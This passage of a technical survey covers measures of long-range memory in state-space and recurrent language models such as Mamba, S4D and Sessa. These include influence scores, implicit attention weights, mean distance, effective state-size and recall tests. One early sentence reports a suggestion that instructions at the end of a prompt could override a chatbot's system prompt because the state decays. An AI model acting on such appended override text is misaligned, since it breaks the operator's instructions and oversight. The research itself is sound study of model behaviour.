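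The most likely cause is the gate. H3, an earlier state-space model whose decay factors don't depend on the input, loses far less than Mamba or RWKV, whose factors do. Unfamiliar noise may produce large step sizes that wipe the state just before the model answers. Yu and Erichson (2025), in *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing*, saw a similar failure in a simpler test. Their models received a number, then a run of zeros and one random vector, and had to output the number's size. A Mamba layer failed when the number was small and the final vector large, but S4D worked in every setting.

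Wang and colleagues suggest that instructions at the end of a prompt could override a chatbot's system prompt for the same reason. They tested this kind of attack only on images, by pasting in pixels from an image of another class.

Wang and colleagues also fixed one decay factor in the state at exactly 1, so that part of the state doesn't decay and the theorem no longer applies. Small two-layer Mamba models then recalled 56.4% of associations from lists of 256 key-value pairs, up from 36.0%, which suggests that decay was limiting recall. In four-layer models, fixing a factor at 0 instead, so that part of the state keeps nothing from earlier steps, raised accuracy from 33.5% to 52.2%. Longer memory can't explain that gain, which they attribute to neighbouring tokens blurring together less. With both changes, the four-layer models reached 81.6%.

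### Where derivatives mislead

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to the input, but text can only change by whole tokens. Replacing Halvorsen with Dahl in the inspection report moves the input some distance, and the derivative at the starting point may be a poor guide to how the output changes along the way.

Gates make this worse. The sigmoid is almost flat over most of its range, as *Learning Over Long Time Lags* (2016) notes in its account of vanishing gradients. Suppose the state holds a 7 and the next token, a comma, writes nothing and feeds −8 into the gate's sigmoid. The gate opens by only 0.0003, and the slope of the new state with respect to the gate's input is −0.0023. Judging by that slope, replacing the comma with a token that feeds in +5 should lower the state by 0.03. It actually lowers the state by 6.95, from almost 7 to 0.05. The comma's influence score is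 close to zero because the gate is nearly shut, even though a different token in the same place would have almost erased the state.

Influence scores also depend on the scale a model uses to represent its tokens. If we multiply every input by 10 and divide the weights that read it by 10, the model makes the same predictions, but every score falls to a tenth. The absolute scores of two models are therefore not comparable, although the shapes of their curves may be. A score also doesn't measure how much an input contributes to the output. With a coefficient of 0.81, inputs of 0.01 and 10 have the same score, but the first contributes 0.0081 and the second contributes 8.1.

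**Normalisation.** One remedy is to divide each score by the total for the same output. In real models each input is a vector, so Yu and Erichson first combine all the derivatives for position k into a single size, ‖J_k‖, the square root of the sum of their squares. They then compute

S_k = ‖J_k‖ / (sum of ‖J_j‖ over all positions j)

These shares add up to 1, and multiplying every raw score by the same factor does not change them. However, each token's share depends on all the other tokens. If a distant token has a raw score of 0.1 and the recent tokens total 0.9, its share is 10%. If the recent total then falls to 0.1, the share rises to 50%, even though the distant token's effect on the output has not changed. A high share can therefore mean either strong influence from far back or weak influence from nearby.

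Changing the size of a single input can also shift the shares sharply. Yu and Erichson prove that if an input vector opens the gate of a Mamba layer, then as the vector grows, the shares of all earlier inputs shrink faster than any power of its size. If the vector closes the gate, its own share shrinks this fast instead. In S4D, the shares don't depend on the input. Many Mamba implementations use normalisation layers to limit this problem by keeping the vectors similar in size.

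**From one layer to many.** The theorem covers a single layer, and stacking layers can change the curve. Take two layers with a constant decay of a and with B and C equal to 1. An input can pass from the lower layer to the upper one at any position from s to t, which gives t − s + 1 routes, each with a total decay of a^(t−s). The derivative is therefore

(t − s + 1) × a^(t−s)

When a = 0.99, a token 99 steps back has a score of 0.37 with one layer and 37 with two. The two-layer score rises with distance for about the first hundred tokens, then falls.

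Horbatko proves an upper bound on this influence for deep Mamba stacks that do not freeze time. For L layers and a distance of ℓ, the bound is proportional to (1 + ℓ)^(L−1) e^(−cℓ), where c is the slowest layer's decay rate. The exponential factor eventually drives the bound toward zero. But with 48 layers and c = 0.01, the expression stays above 1 until ℓ is about 51,000, whereas e^(−cℓ) alone falls to about 10⁻³⁶ by ℓ = 8,192. Both are upper limits, so the real influence could be much smaller. Measuring it requires differentiating the whole trained model.

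Experiments suggest that depth helps models use long contexts, up to a point. When Wang and colleagues trained Mamba models with 16 to 72 layers, deeper models had an advantage with contexts of 8,192 tokens but not with 2,048. Past a certain depth, the gains levelled off and then reversed.

### Sessa: influence that falls as a power of distance

Horbatko designed Sessa, released in April 2026, so that influence can fall more slowly than exponentially. Each position first reads from the text by ordinary attention, which gives a vector f_t. The layer then adds a weighted average of its own earlier outputs:

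s_t = f_t + γ_t × (sum of α_(t,j) s_j over all j < t)

The weights α_(t,j) come from a second attention step and add up to 1, and the gain γ_t lies between −1 and 1. An early token can influence position t directly or through any chain of intermediate outputs. As the distance grows, each route gets weaker, but the number of routes increases.

The simplest case has equal weights and a constant gain of 0.5. An input of 1 at position 0, with nothing after it, gives 1, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3125 as the first four outputs. With a positive gain γ, influence at a distance of ℓ falls as ℓ^(−(1−γ)), or as 1/√ℓ when the gain is 0.5. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens back reduces influence tenfold, while a constant decay of 0.999 per token would reduce it by a factor of about 20,000. Attention spread evenly over the text without feedback gives each of t tokens a weight of 1/t, which also shrinks faster than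 Sessa's influence. Horbatko proves a power-law limit for less regular weights too, if they stay spread out and the gain is small enough.

Sessa computes each output using all the earlier ones instead of a fixed-size state, so it is not a recurrent model in the sense used here. Its computation grows with the square of the text's length, so it lacks the efficiency that makes recurrent models attractive.

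In Horbatko's experiments, Sessa classified long synthetic sequences with 86.0% accuracy, against 79.2% for a Transformer of the same size. Mamba-2, whose training did not converge on the task, scored 5.0%. Horbatko considers this score consistent with a failure to freeze time, but the lack of convergence could have other causes. On short stories, Sessa had a perplexity of 8.37, worse than Mamba-2's 7.72 and the Transformer's 7.67, and removing the feedback improved it to 8.09. These tests measured accuracy and perplexity, so whether influence in a trained Sessa model follows the predicted power law remains to be shown.

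## Decay products and implicit attention weights

Differentiating a whole trained model covers every route from an early token to the output, but it doesn't show which layers carry the influence. To find out, researchers look inside single layers, where the recurrence supplies a number for every pair of positions. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, write each output of a Mamba layer as a weighted sum of the inputs so far, with weights taken from the unrolled recurrence:

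w_(i,j) = C_i (A_i A_(i−1) ··· A_(j+1)) B_j

Here i is the later position and j the earlier one. With the gates held fixed, the size of w_(i,j) is also the influence score. The name "implicit attention weight" comes from the similar weight that a Transformer gives to token j at position i. Unlike a Transformer, Mamba runs without computing these weights, so we have to calculate them separately for each text.

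In Mamba, B_j includes the token's step size Δ_j, so a larger step writes the token more strongly into the state. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) notes this for Mamba-2. The decay product, which is the product of the A factors, gives the share of that contribution that survives to position i. It starts at j + 1 because token j's own decay factor acts only on older content. C_i then determines how much of the surviving contribution reaches the output.

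For example, suppose the state is a single number and three tokens have B values of 1, 0.2 and 0.5. The second token's decay factor is 0.9, the third's is 0.5, and C_3 is 2. In the third output, the first token has a weight of 2 × (0.5 × 0.9) × 1 = 0.9, the second has 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the third has 2 × 0.5 = 1. The first token is further back than the second but has more than four times the weight, because its B value is five times as large.

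These weights add up to 2.1, whereas a Transformer's always add up to 1. *Demystify Mamba in Vision* (2024) points out that Mamba leaves out the division that gives linear attention weights a fixed total, so its weights can have any total. Mamba's weights can also be negative, unlike a Transformer's.

A Mamba layer also has far more sets of implicit attention weights than a similar Transformer layer. It processes many number sequences, called channels, in parallel, and each channel has its own weights. Ali and colleagues compare a tiny Mamba-based image model, which has 384 channels per layer, with a similar Transformer that has 3 attention heads. Summarizing a model's memory in a single figure requires combining all these channels.

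### Four measures

The simplest measure is the decay product. For Mamba-2, where each head has one decay factor per token, *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this product retention strength, but also uses the term for the factor at a single step. If a strength of 0.999 is the product over 8,192 tokens, retention is almost perfect, but if it is the factor at each step, only 0.0003 of the contribution remains after 8,192 tokens.

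A decay product can only fall with distance, so it is always higher for a comma ten tokens back than for a name a thousand tokens back. The full weight can reverse that order, because the name may have entered the state much more strongly. *DeciMamba* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear example from a 130-million-parameter Mamba model trained on the passkey task, where the step sizes in one layer revealed the exact location of the key.

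High retention doesn't guarantee that the model can recover a token. Chen and colleagues show that reading one token from the state returns its contribution plus a little of every other token whose B overlaps with the C used for reading. Suppose all decay products are 0.9 and all inputs are 1. If the wanted token's B overlaps fully with C, that token contributes 0.9. If 1,000 other tokens each overlap by 0.01, they contribute 9 in total, ten times as much as the wanted token.

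A second measure is the distance over which the weights stay above a threshold. *LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025) defines a channel's receptive field, the stretch of text that noticeably affects its output, as the span containing all weights greater than 0.001. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba model trained on 2,000-token sequences, most channels had short receptive fields. Others, which the paper calls global channels, covered roughly the whole 2,000 tokens but did not cover a 16,000-token text.

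A channel with a fixed reach would give the same result. If its weights stay above 0.001 for 6,900 tokens, it covers all of a 2,000-token text but 43% of a 16,000-token one. These maps alone therefore don't show that the channels remember less in longer texts.

Ye and colleagues sort channels automatically using the decay product over the whole training length, and call a channel global if the product exceeds a second threshold. They chose this threshold separately for each model, from 11 candidates between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 0.5, based on accuracy on a benchmark of long-text tasks. The last column below converts the threshold into a half-life, the number of tokens in which a contribution halves, assuming steady decay.

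| Model | Training length | Threshold | Half-life at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,000 | 10⁻³⁰ | 20 tokens |
| Zamba2-1.2B (Mamba-2 with attention) | 4,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 241 tokens |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 2,000 | 0.05 | 463 tokens |

In Mamba-1.4B, a channel can count as global even if a token's contribution halves every 20 tokens. The thresholds for counting a channel as global are settings in a method for extending the model's context, so they are poor evidence of how long these models retain information. The benchmark results also give little basis for choosing a threshold. For Mamba2-1.3B, average accuracy stayed between 14.9% and 17.3% for thresholds from 0.075 down to 0.00001.

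Gopal, Pirbadian and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Memory for Edge Language Models*, save a model's state after it has read a passage and load it later, so that the model doesn't have to read the passage again. They define the effective memory length as the smallest number of tokens, counted back from the end of the passage, over which the decay product falls below a chosen threshold ε. With ε = 0.001, they report that roughly the last 256 tokens of a 512-token passage dominate the memory of their 1.2-billion-parameter state-space model.

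They add that each token beyond this length contributes less than ε to the state. That is true only if no token writes a number larger than 1. A token that writes 50 still contributes 0.045 when the decay product is 0.0009, which is more than the 0.005 contributed by a token that writes 0.01 at a product of 0.5. The model also has 4,096 state numbers in each of 24 layers, with different decay rates, and the definition doesn't specify how to combine their lengths into one.

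As further support, Gopal and colleagues compare loading a saved state with rereading the passage, on questions about passages of different lengths. The two methods did equally well on passages under 300 tokens. On passages of 2,400 tokens or more, loading the state scored 45 and rereading scored 60 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. They attribute this gap to decay in the state. But they prove that loading the state and rereading the passage are the same computation, apart from rounding. The state decays just as much when the model rereads the passage, so decay can't explain the gap.

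The fourth measure is Mamba Mean Distance, with which Ben-Kish and colleagues estimate how far back a layer draws its information on average. They adapted it from a similar measure for Transformers. For the last position L, they take the absolute value of each weight, divide by the total to get shares, and average the distances using those shares:

p_j = |w_(L,j)| / (sum of |w_(L,k)| over all positions k)

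Mamba Mean Distance = Σ p_j (L − j), summed over j from 1 to L

In the three-token example, the tokens 2, 1 and 0 steps back have weights 0.9, 0.2 and 1. The mean distance is (0.9 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) / 2.1, or about 0.95 tokens.

Ben-Kish and colleagues considered using derivatives of the whole model instead. They decided against it partly because a derivative of the loss also depends on the task and the correct answer, and partly because mean distance is easier to apply to a single layer. They use mean distance to find the layers with the longest reach, and they suggest extending it to other recurrent models with implicit attention weights, such as RWKV.

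### One decay, several lengths

Suppose the decay factor is always 0.99, and B and C are 1. The weight k tokens back is then 0.99^k, and the measures give the following lengths:

- The half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or 69 tokens.
- In a long text, the mean distance is 0.99 / (1 − 0.99), or 99 tokens.
- The weights stay above 0.001 for 687 tokens.
- The effective memory length for ε = 0.001 is 688 tokens, because that is where the product first falls below ε.

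All four are correct descriptions of the same layer, so a figure for "memory length" means little until we know which measure produced it.

The distance over which weights stay above a threshold also depends on how strongly each token enters the state. In Gu and Dao's simplest case, a gate that keeps 99% of the old state admits 1% of the new token, so the weights start at 0.01 instead of 1. The table compares the two cases.

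| Decay | Half-life | Mean distance | Span above 0.001 if B = 1 | Span above 0.001 if B = 1 − decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 65 | 43 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 99 | 687 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 999 | 6,904 | none |

In the bottom row, a new token enters with a weight of exactly 0.001, so no weight ever exceeds the threshold, and the layer with the slowest decay appears to have no memory. In a trained layer, B and C can be larger than they are here, but a threshold on the weights will still tend to understate the reach of channels where tokens enter with small weights that decay slowly.

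### What normalising hides

Mamba Mean Distance avoids this problem because it divides by the total weight, which removes the overall scale. If we multiply every weight in the 0.99 example by a millionth, the mean distance is still 99 tokens, even though the layer's output is almost zero. The span of weights above 0.001, by contrast, falls to zero.

Rescaling has produced misleading plots. Ali and colleagues rescaled the absolute weights in each Mamba map before plotting them, which made certain tokens in some maps appear to influence many later positions. They note that in practice these parts of the map "have little activity".

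Averaging over channels makes this worse. Suppose one channel has weights that total 10 and a mean distance of 20 tokens, while another has weights that total 0.00001 and a mean distance of 1,500. The average of the two mean distances is 760 tokens, even though nearly all of the combined weight is on much more recent tokens.

Layers with very different weight distributions can also have the same mean distance. If a layer gives equal weight to each of the last 1,000 tokens, its mean distance is 499.5. The mean is the same for a layer that gives half its weight to the current token and half to the token 999 steps back, but that layer uses nothing in between. In our inspection report, the first layer would mix the surveyor's name with 999 other tokens, while the second could pick out the name but would miss everything else.

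In their main experiment, Ben-Kish and colleagues divide the mean distance by the length of the text, which adds another complication. The table shows the result for two layers that stay the same as the text gets longer, one with a flat window of 1,000 tokens and one with a constant decay of 0.999.

| Text length | Flat window: mean distance | Divided by length | Constant decay: mean distance | Divided by length |
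|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 | 417 | 0.42 |
| 4,000 | 500 | 0.12 | 925 | 0.23 |
| 16,000 | 500 | 0.03 | 999 | 0.06 |

As the text gets longer, the window's score falls from 0.50 to 0.03, although the window reaches as far back as before. With constant decay, the raw average distance rises at first, because a short text cuts off the distant tokens that would otherwise raise it. The score, which divides this distance by the text length, still falls.

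### The DeciMamba experiment

Ben-Kish and colleagues trained Mamba language models with 80 million parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using several training lengths. They measured Mamba Mean Distance on texts of increasing length, averaging over all layers and channels and over 100 test examples. The raw distance rose with text length, but the distance divided by text length fell. They conclude that the share of the context the model uses "drops dramatically".

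The paper's main text gives the length of the test text as the divisor, but the figure's caption gives the training length. An appendix explains the choice of measure but doesn't resolve the inconsistency. The main text must be right, because each model has only one training length, and dividing a rising curve by a constant can't make it fall.

The models' average reach increased in longer texts, but more slowly than the length of the text. This increase doesn't show that the models adapted to longer texts, since a layer with constant decay would produce both the raw and the relative distance curves.

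The same study contains better evidence of a change. Because the decay product depends on the sum of the step sizes, Ben-Kish and colleagues tracked that sum from the second token to the last in each layer. If the average step size stays the same, the sum grows in proportion to text length, as it did in most layers. In layers 16 and 17, which had the longest reach, the sum started small but grew exponentially. The average step must therefore have been larger in longer texts, so each token erased more of the past. For a state number with A = −1, a sum of 3 leaves 5% of the first token's contribution, while a sum of 30 leaves about 10⁻¹³.

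The implicit attention weights in layer 17 of a 130-million-parameter model trained on 2,000-token passkey texts are consistent with this explanation. At 2,000 tokens, they linked positions throughout the text. At 16,000, the links from the end of the text to its beginning had vanished. But the step-size sums are averages over channels, so a few channels with very large steps could have caused much of the growth.

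### What the weights leave out

Each weight is a sum over the numbers in the state, and its terms can have opposite signs and cancel. For example, suppose a state has two numbers, which are multiplied by 0.99 and 0.98 at each token. A token writes 1 to both, and the output is the first number minus the second. Just after the token enters, its weight is 1 − 1 = 0. Its weight peaks 69 tokens later, at 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. Both decay products fall throughout, so they are highest when the token has just entered and has no effect on the output.

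Contributions from different tokens can also cancel. If two distant tokens have equal inputs and weights of 0.5 and −0.5, their combined contribution is zero. Mamba Mean Distance counts both in full because it uses absolute values.

Like influence scores, implicit attention weights leave out the size of the input and depend on the scale a model uses for its tokens. In the 0.99 example, multiplying all the weights by 10 and dividing all the inputs by 10 doesn't change the output, but it lengthens the span over which the weights exceed 0.001 from 687 tokens to 916.

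**Convolutions and gates.** A Mamba layer does more than run the recurrence. Beforehand, a short convolution blends each token with a few of its predecessors, and an activation function rescales the result. Afterwards, a gate computed from the current token multiplies the output. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, combine all these steps into one matrix of weights:

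H = gate × recurrence weights × activation × convolution

For Mamba-2, they add the normalisation that follows the gate.

They tested both kinds of weights on an image classifier by masking pixels in order of weight. If the weights identify the important pixels, accuracy should fall sharply when the highest-ranked pixels are masked first and fall little when the lowest-ranked are masked first. The full weights did better than the recurrence weights alone in both tests. With the highest-ranked pixels masked first, the area under the accuracy curve over masking levels from 10% to 90% was 13.3 for the full weights and 17.3 for the recurrence weights. With the lowest-ranked masked first, it was 47.7 for the full weights and 34.0 for the recurrence weights.

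Another test measured how well maps built from the weights matched the outlines of objects in images:

| Steps included in the weights | Pixels classified correctly |
|---|---|
| All | 79.6% |
| All except activation | 79.3% |
| All except gate | 75.1% |
| Recurrence only | 72.4% |
| All except convolution | 70.0% |

Leaving out only the convolution did more harm than keeping only the recurrence, so a partial correction can be worse than none. The gains were smaller in language models. In models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, the full weights improved scores by about 2% in one test and 10–13% in another.

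The convolution moves influence by only a few positions. The activation scales each earlier token separately, so it can change the mean distance. The gate multiplies all the weights for one output by the same number, which cancels out of Mamba Mean Distance. So a channel whose gate is nearly closed contributes almost nothing at that position but still counts fully in the average.

Implicit attention weights describe one layer at a time, so they miss the longer-range influence that tokens can have through a stack of layers. Ali and colleagues combine layers with a method called attention rollout. For each layer, they average the weights over channels and add 1 to each token's weight on itself to account for the residual connection, which carries the token's representation past the layer unchanged. They then multiply the layers' matrices together.

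Suppose two layers each give a weight of 0.5 to the previous token and nothing else. Rollout gives the token one step back a weight of 1, because two routes reach it with a weight of 0.5 each. The token two steps back gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although neither layer reaches that far alone.

Rollout can also understate a token's influence. If a token has a weight of 1 in one channel and −1 in another, the average is 0, even though a later layer could use the two channels separately. Rollout also holds the weights fixed, so it omits an early token's effect on the gates of higher layers.

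## What the state holds: effective state-size, reconstruction and recall tests

An implicit attention weight links one earlier token to one later output. Together, a layer's weights also show how many numbers the layer has to carry from the past into the future. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues, 2025) arranges the weights in a grid with one row per output and one column per input. For a position i, it takes the block with the rows from i onwards and the columns before i, which contains every weight from a past input to a present or future output. Effective state-size is the rank of that block, which is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others.

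### Why the rank gives the smallest state

Each weight in the block is a product of two parts:

w_(t,s) = [C_t A_t ··· A_i] × [A_(i−1) ··· A_(s+1) B_s]

The first bracket describes how output t depends on the state just before position i, and the second describes what remains of token s in that state. If the state has N numbers, every row of the block is a weighted sum of the same N rows, so the rank can't exceed N. Conversely, if the rank is r, r weighted sums of the past inputs are enough to compute every later output, so the state only has to hold those r sums. In a linear system with fixed weights, the rank therefore equals the smallest state size that can produce the same outputs.

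For example, in a layer with a constant decay of 0.9 and B and C equal to 1, the inputs x_0 and x_1 have weights of 0.81 and 0.9 in the output y_2, and 0.729 and 0.81 in y_3. If these weights are written as a matrix with one row per output, the second row is 0.9 times the first, so the rank is 1 and the state needs to hold only one number. In a layer that repeats its input two steps late, the weights are 1 and 0 in y_2, and 0 and 1 in y_3. Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the state has to hold two inputs at once.

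In Mamba and other models whose gates depend on the input, the rank is only a lower bound on the state size the model needs, because the calculation uses later tokens that the model had not yet read. Suppose a state holds the surveyor's name in one number and the survey date in another, and the text ends with a question about one of them. The final output depends only on the number asked about, so the block for that output has rank 1. But the model has to hold both numbers until the question arrives, because either could be needed.

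Effective state-size also leaves out anything in the state that no later output reads, so it measures use, not retention.

### Tolerance and entropy

In a trained model, some rows are almost but not exactly weighted sums of others. Parnichkun and colleagues therefore use the block's singular values, which are the strengths of the separate patterns that link past inputs to later outputs. The tolerance version of effective state-size counts the singular values above a chosen threshold. The entropy version needs no threshold. It divides each singular value by their total to get shares p_m, then computes

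exp( −Σ p_m ln p_m )

Suppose the singular values are 0.9 and 0.1. They already add up to 1, so the entropy version is exp(0.095 + 0.230), or 1.38. The tolerance version is 2 with a threshold of 0.05 and 1 with a threshold of 0.5.

If we divide both singular values by a million, the entropy version is still 1.38, but the tolerance version is 0 at either threshold. The entropy version can therefore give a normal-looking value for a layer whose past has almost no effect. Mamba Mean Distance has the same fault. Parnichkun and colleagues warn of this and use a threshold of 0.001 when they look for layers that have stopped using their state. They also caution against comparing entropy values at different positions in a text, because the normalisation differs between positions.

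### The same rank at any distance

Neither version depends on which tokens a layer remembers. Here are four simple layers, with the rank for a position in the middle of a long text:

| What the layer outputs | Rank | Distance to the tokens it uses |
|---|---|---|
| The previous token | 1 | 1 |
| The first token of the text | 1 | The whole text so far |
| The sum of all tokens so far | 1 | Every distance |
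| The token 1,000 steps back | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A layer with rank 1 could have the shortest possible memory or the longest. The last layer needs a large state because it has to hold every token it will later repeat, but a layer could also reach rank 1,000 by using only the last 1,000 tokens in many different ways. Parnichkun and colleagues calculate the rank using the columns for all past tokens. To measure distant memory, we could instead use only the columns for tokens more than 1,000 positions back.

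### Associative recall

Their main test is associative recall, in which a model reads a list of key-value pairs and must then give the values for several of the keys. They trained small models of four designs on lists of 8 to 128 pairs, in sequences of 64 to 2,048 tokens. Three designs were recurrent: linear attention, which has no decay; a weighted version with learned decay factors that don't depend on the input; and gated linear attention. The fourth was an ordinary Transformer.

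Accuracy correlated much more strongly with effective state-size per pair than with actual state size per pair. Without dividing by the number of pairs, the correlation mostly disappeared. Part of it may therefore come from the divisor, since longer lists are harder and the division also lowers the measure as lists grow. But both measures have the same divisor, so effective state-size must also contribute to the correlation.

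Effective state-size distinguishes two kinds of failure. In state saturation, it is close to the actual state size, so the model has run out of room. In state collapse, the state is large enough but the model barely uses it. The gated and weighted models collapsed on lists of 128 pairs, while linear attention did not. Parnichkun and colleagues attribute this to the decay factors, whose products shrink over a long sequence and make the singular values shrink too. When they added a training penalty that pushed the factors towards 1, recall in both collapsing designs went from worse than linear attention's to better. This supports their explanation more strongly than the correlations do, because the penalty changed the supposed cause and recall improved.

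Effective state-size doesn't always change with accuracy, however. In some example runs, it fell sharply in the recurrent models during the first ten passes of training, while accuracy stayed flat.

### Dips between texts

In large language models, effective state-size dips at tokens that mark the end of a text. Parnichkun and colleagues gave Falcon Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model, a few unrelated sentences separated by these markers, and its effective state-size fell at each marker. The dips were much smaller when full stops replaced the markers. A Transformer of similar size showed little difference between markers and full stops.

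Parnichkun and colleagues also trained four models with a billion parameters each on the same data. The Transformer had the clearest dips, followed by gated linear attention and then weighted linear attention, while plain linear attention had none. The models ranked in much the same order at predicting the second token of a pair that had already occurred in the text, although the first three had similar overall perplexity. The researchers conclude that good recall requires the ability to change how much of the state is in use, but a similar ranking across only four models is at best suggestive evidence for this.

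A dip in effective state-size limits what older tokens can do. The blocks for later positions contain the same old columns but fewer rows, so at a fixed threshold the old tokens can't account for a later rise. If a layer's effective state-size is 5 at a separator, everything before the separator can affect that layer's later outputs in at most five independent ways above the threshold, with the gates taken as given. But one of those five could be very strong, so a low value doesn't rule out a large influence.

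### Reconstructing the text from the state

We can also train a second network to recover past tokens from the state, instead of analysing the weights. Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018) did this in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, using LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM) that read text one character at a time. They froze the original network and trained a separate decoder for each layer and distance. For example, they trained one decoder to identify the character two steps back and another to identify the character three steps back.

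The decoders' accuracy in recovering earlier characters from the state fell steadily with distance, at a different rate for each character. Accuracy was also lower in the deeper layers of the language models, and making the decoders for those layers twice as deep helped only a little. How well the state preserved a character had little to do with how well the network predicted it. The state preserved "q" well, but the network was poor at predicting when a "q" would come next, whereas "y" was preserved poorly but predicted well.

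*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* applies the idea to whole passages. The researchers ran a frozen Mamba model over 4 to 256 tokens and copied its final state into a second Mamba, which they had trained to write out the passage. They scored the result by its word overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. With a 130-million-parameter model, the score was 98.6 for 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256. At 256 tokens, it also depended heavily on the kind of text:

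| Text | Score at 256 tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
| Equivalent tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Random numbers | 0.5 |

In news articles, the reconstructions left out 50.8% of numbers, the highest rate of any part of speech, and 35.8% of organisation names, the highest rate of any kind of name. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, these rates fell to 22.7% and 12.3%. The paper links the losses to how rare the words are in training text. In a sample of that text, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, and each distinct determiner (words like "the") about 16,000 times.

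These scores partly measure how well the decoder guesses. The decoder is itself a language model, so it can write "States" after "United" without any help from the state, but it can't guess a random number. Ordinary text would therefore score higher than random numbers even if the state preserved both equally well. Running the decoder from an empty state would show how much it can guess. Conversely, the decoder may fail to recover information that the state contains, as the researchers acknowledge.

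The study provides little evidence about distance, because its longest passages have 256 tokens and its accounts of the effect of position conflict. According to the text, the decoder lost early tokens up to six times as often as late ones, but the caption of the accompanying figure describes more errors at later positions.

Successful reconstruction is weaker evidence of influence when the decoder is better, because a good decoder can recover information that the model doesn't use. With a constant decay of 0.999, for example, a token's contribution shrinks by a factor of about 3,600 after 8,192 tokens. A decoder can multiply what is left by that factor and recover the token perfectly, provided that nothing else in the state obscures it. If the model itself doesn't amplify what is left, the token has practically no influence on the prediction. Reconstruction therefore measures what a particular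 decoder can extract from the state, which may be more or less than what the model uses.

### MemMamba's fidelity measures

*MemMamba* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes two further measures of how well a model preserves early tokens, but neither, as calculated in the paper, compares an early position with a late one.

Expected Token Memory Fidelity is defined as the average cosine similarity between a token's original representation and its reconstruction at another position. To save computation, the paper uses the same position for both. The reconstruction is the average of all vocabulary entries' representations, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. The score therefore measures how similar the predicted next token is to the current one, so a model could predict perfectly and still score badly. The paper describes a supplementary analysis that compares positions 8,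 16 or 32 tokens apart, but these distances are still short and the reconstruction has the same problem.

Expected Cross-Layer Memory Fidelity compares layers instead of positions. It fits a linear map from the activations X of one layer to the activations Y of a later layer, at the same tokens, and computes

1 − (size of the error in predicting Y) / (size of X)

This score doesn't measure memory over time. It also divides by the size of X when it should divide by the size of Y. If X has size 1 and Y has size 0.01, a map that always predicts zero gets a score of 0.99 without preserving anything. These measures add no reliable information about distant tokens.

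### Recall by position

Recall tests avoid the problem of a decoder that is too strong, since the model itself has to produce the answer. Two studies from 2025 found an advantage for the first items in a list. This would not happen if contributions simply faded with distance, because recall would then be worst for the first item and improve steadily towards the last.

*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* tested Falcon Mamba and a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba on lists of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara", followed by a prompt such as "Mike likes". Recall was best at the beginning and end of the list and worst in the middle. The drop in the middle was larger when every statement used the same verb.

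Fading can still be part of the explanation if the first item enters the state more strongly than the others. Suppose contributions decay by 1% per token, and the first item starts with a weight of 1 while all the others start with 0.3. After 100 tokens, the first item has a weight of 0.37, an item 50 tokens back has 0.18, and the latest item has 0.30. This gives the same U shape, although every contribution fades at the same rate.

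To find the channels that preserve the first statement, the researchers selected those in which more than 70% of the state numbers had a decay product of at least 0.7 from the second token to the end of the list. In the three layers with the most such channels, interfering with them sharply reduced recall of the first statement, whereas interfering with the same number of random channels did not. But a list of eight statements has only about 32 tokens, so a channel could qualify even if its contents halved every 60 tokens or so, which is far too fast to preserve anything over thousands of tokens.

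In another test, starting one layer of Falcon Mamba from random values instead of a zero state improved recall in the middle of the list, which flattened the U-shaped recall curve. The proposed explanation is that the zero state favours early items. This fits Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's idea that models trained from a zero state overfit to their first few tokens, but the test covered only one layer and a short recall task.

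In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, Morita (2025) tested S4, an ancestor of Mamba whose decay doesn't depend on the input. A one-layer model received a list of 64, 128 or 256 different integers, followed by a series of test integers, and had to classify each test integer as in the list or not. It was most accurate on the first integers in the list, and for lists of up to 128, its accuracy on them hardly declined as testing went on. It was least accurate on the last integers in the list when they were tested immediately. An LSTM trained on the same task was equally accurate at every position.

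Morita doesn't explain why the newest items did so badly. The numbers in the state may cancel each other at first, so that an item's weight starts at zero and peaks dozens of tokens later, as in the earlier example with decay factors of 0.99 and 0.98. The result may not carry over to Mamba, which answered perfectly even at the hardest settings and so showed no differences between positions.

Recall tests like these don't measure how much the first item in a list, or the first sentence of a report, affects predictions when nothing in the text requires the model to recall it.

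### Capture and retention

A wrong answer could mean that the item never entered memory or that it entered and was lost. Li, Yeh and Li (2026), in *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents*, separate the two in a different kind of system. A recurrent memory agent is a language model that reads a long document in chunks and rewrites a short set of notes after each one. It answers the question from the final notes alone. The notes play the role of a state but consist of ordinary text, so anyone can search them for the answer. Li and colleagues define two rates:

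- The capture rate is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears in the notes at some point.
- The retention rate is the share of those questions for which it is still there at the end.

Multiplying the capture rate by the retention rate gives the share of questions whose answer is in the final notes. In a standard agent called MemAgent, the capture rate stayed about the same for documents of 7,000 to 896,000 tokens, while the retention rate fell below 30%. Retention and accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 across document lengths and two agents. This is weak evidence on its own, because any two quantities that fall as documents get longer will be correlated.

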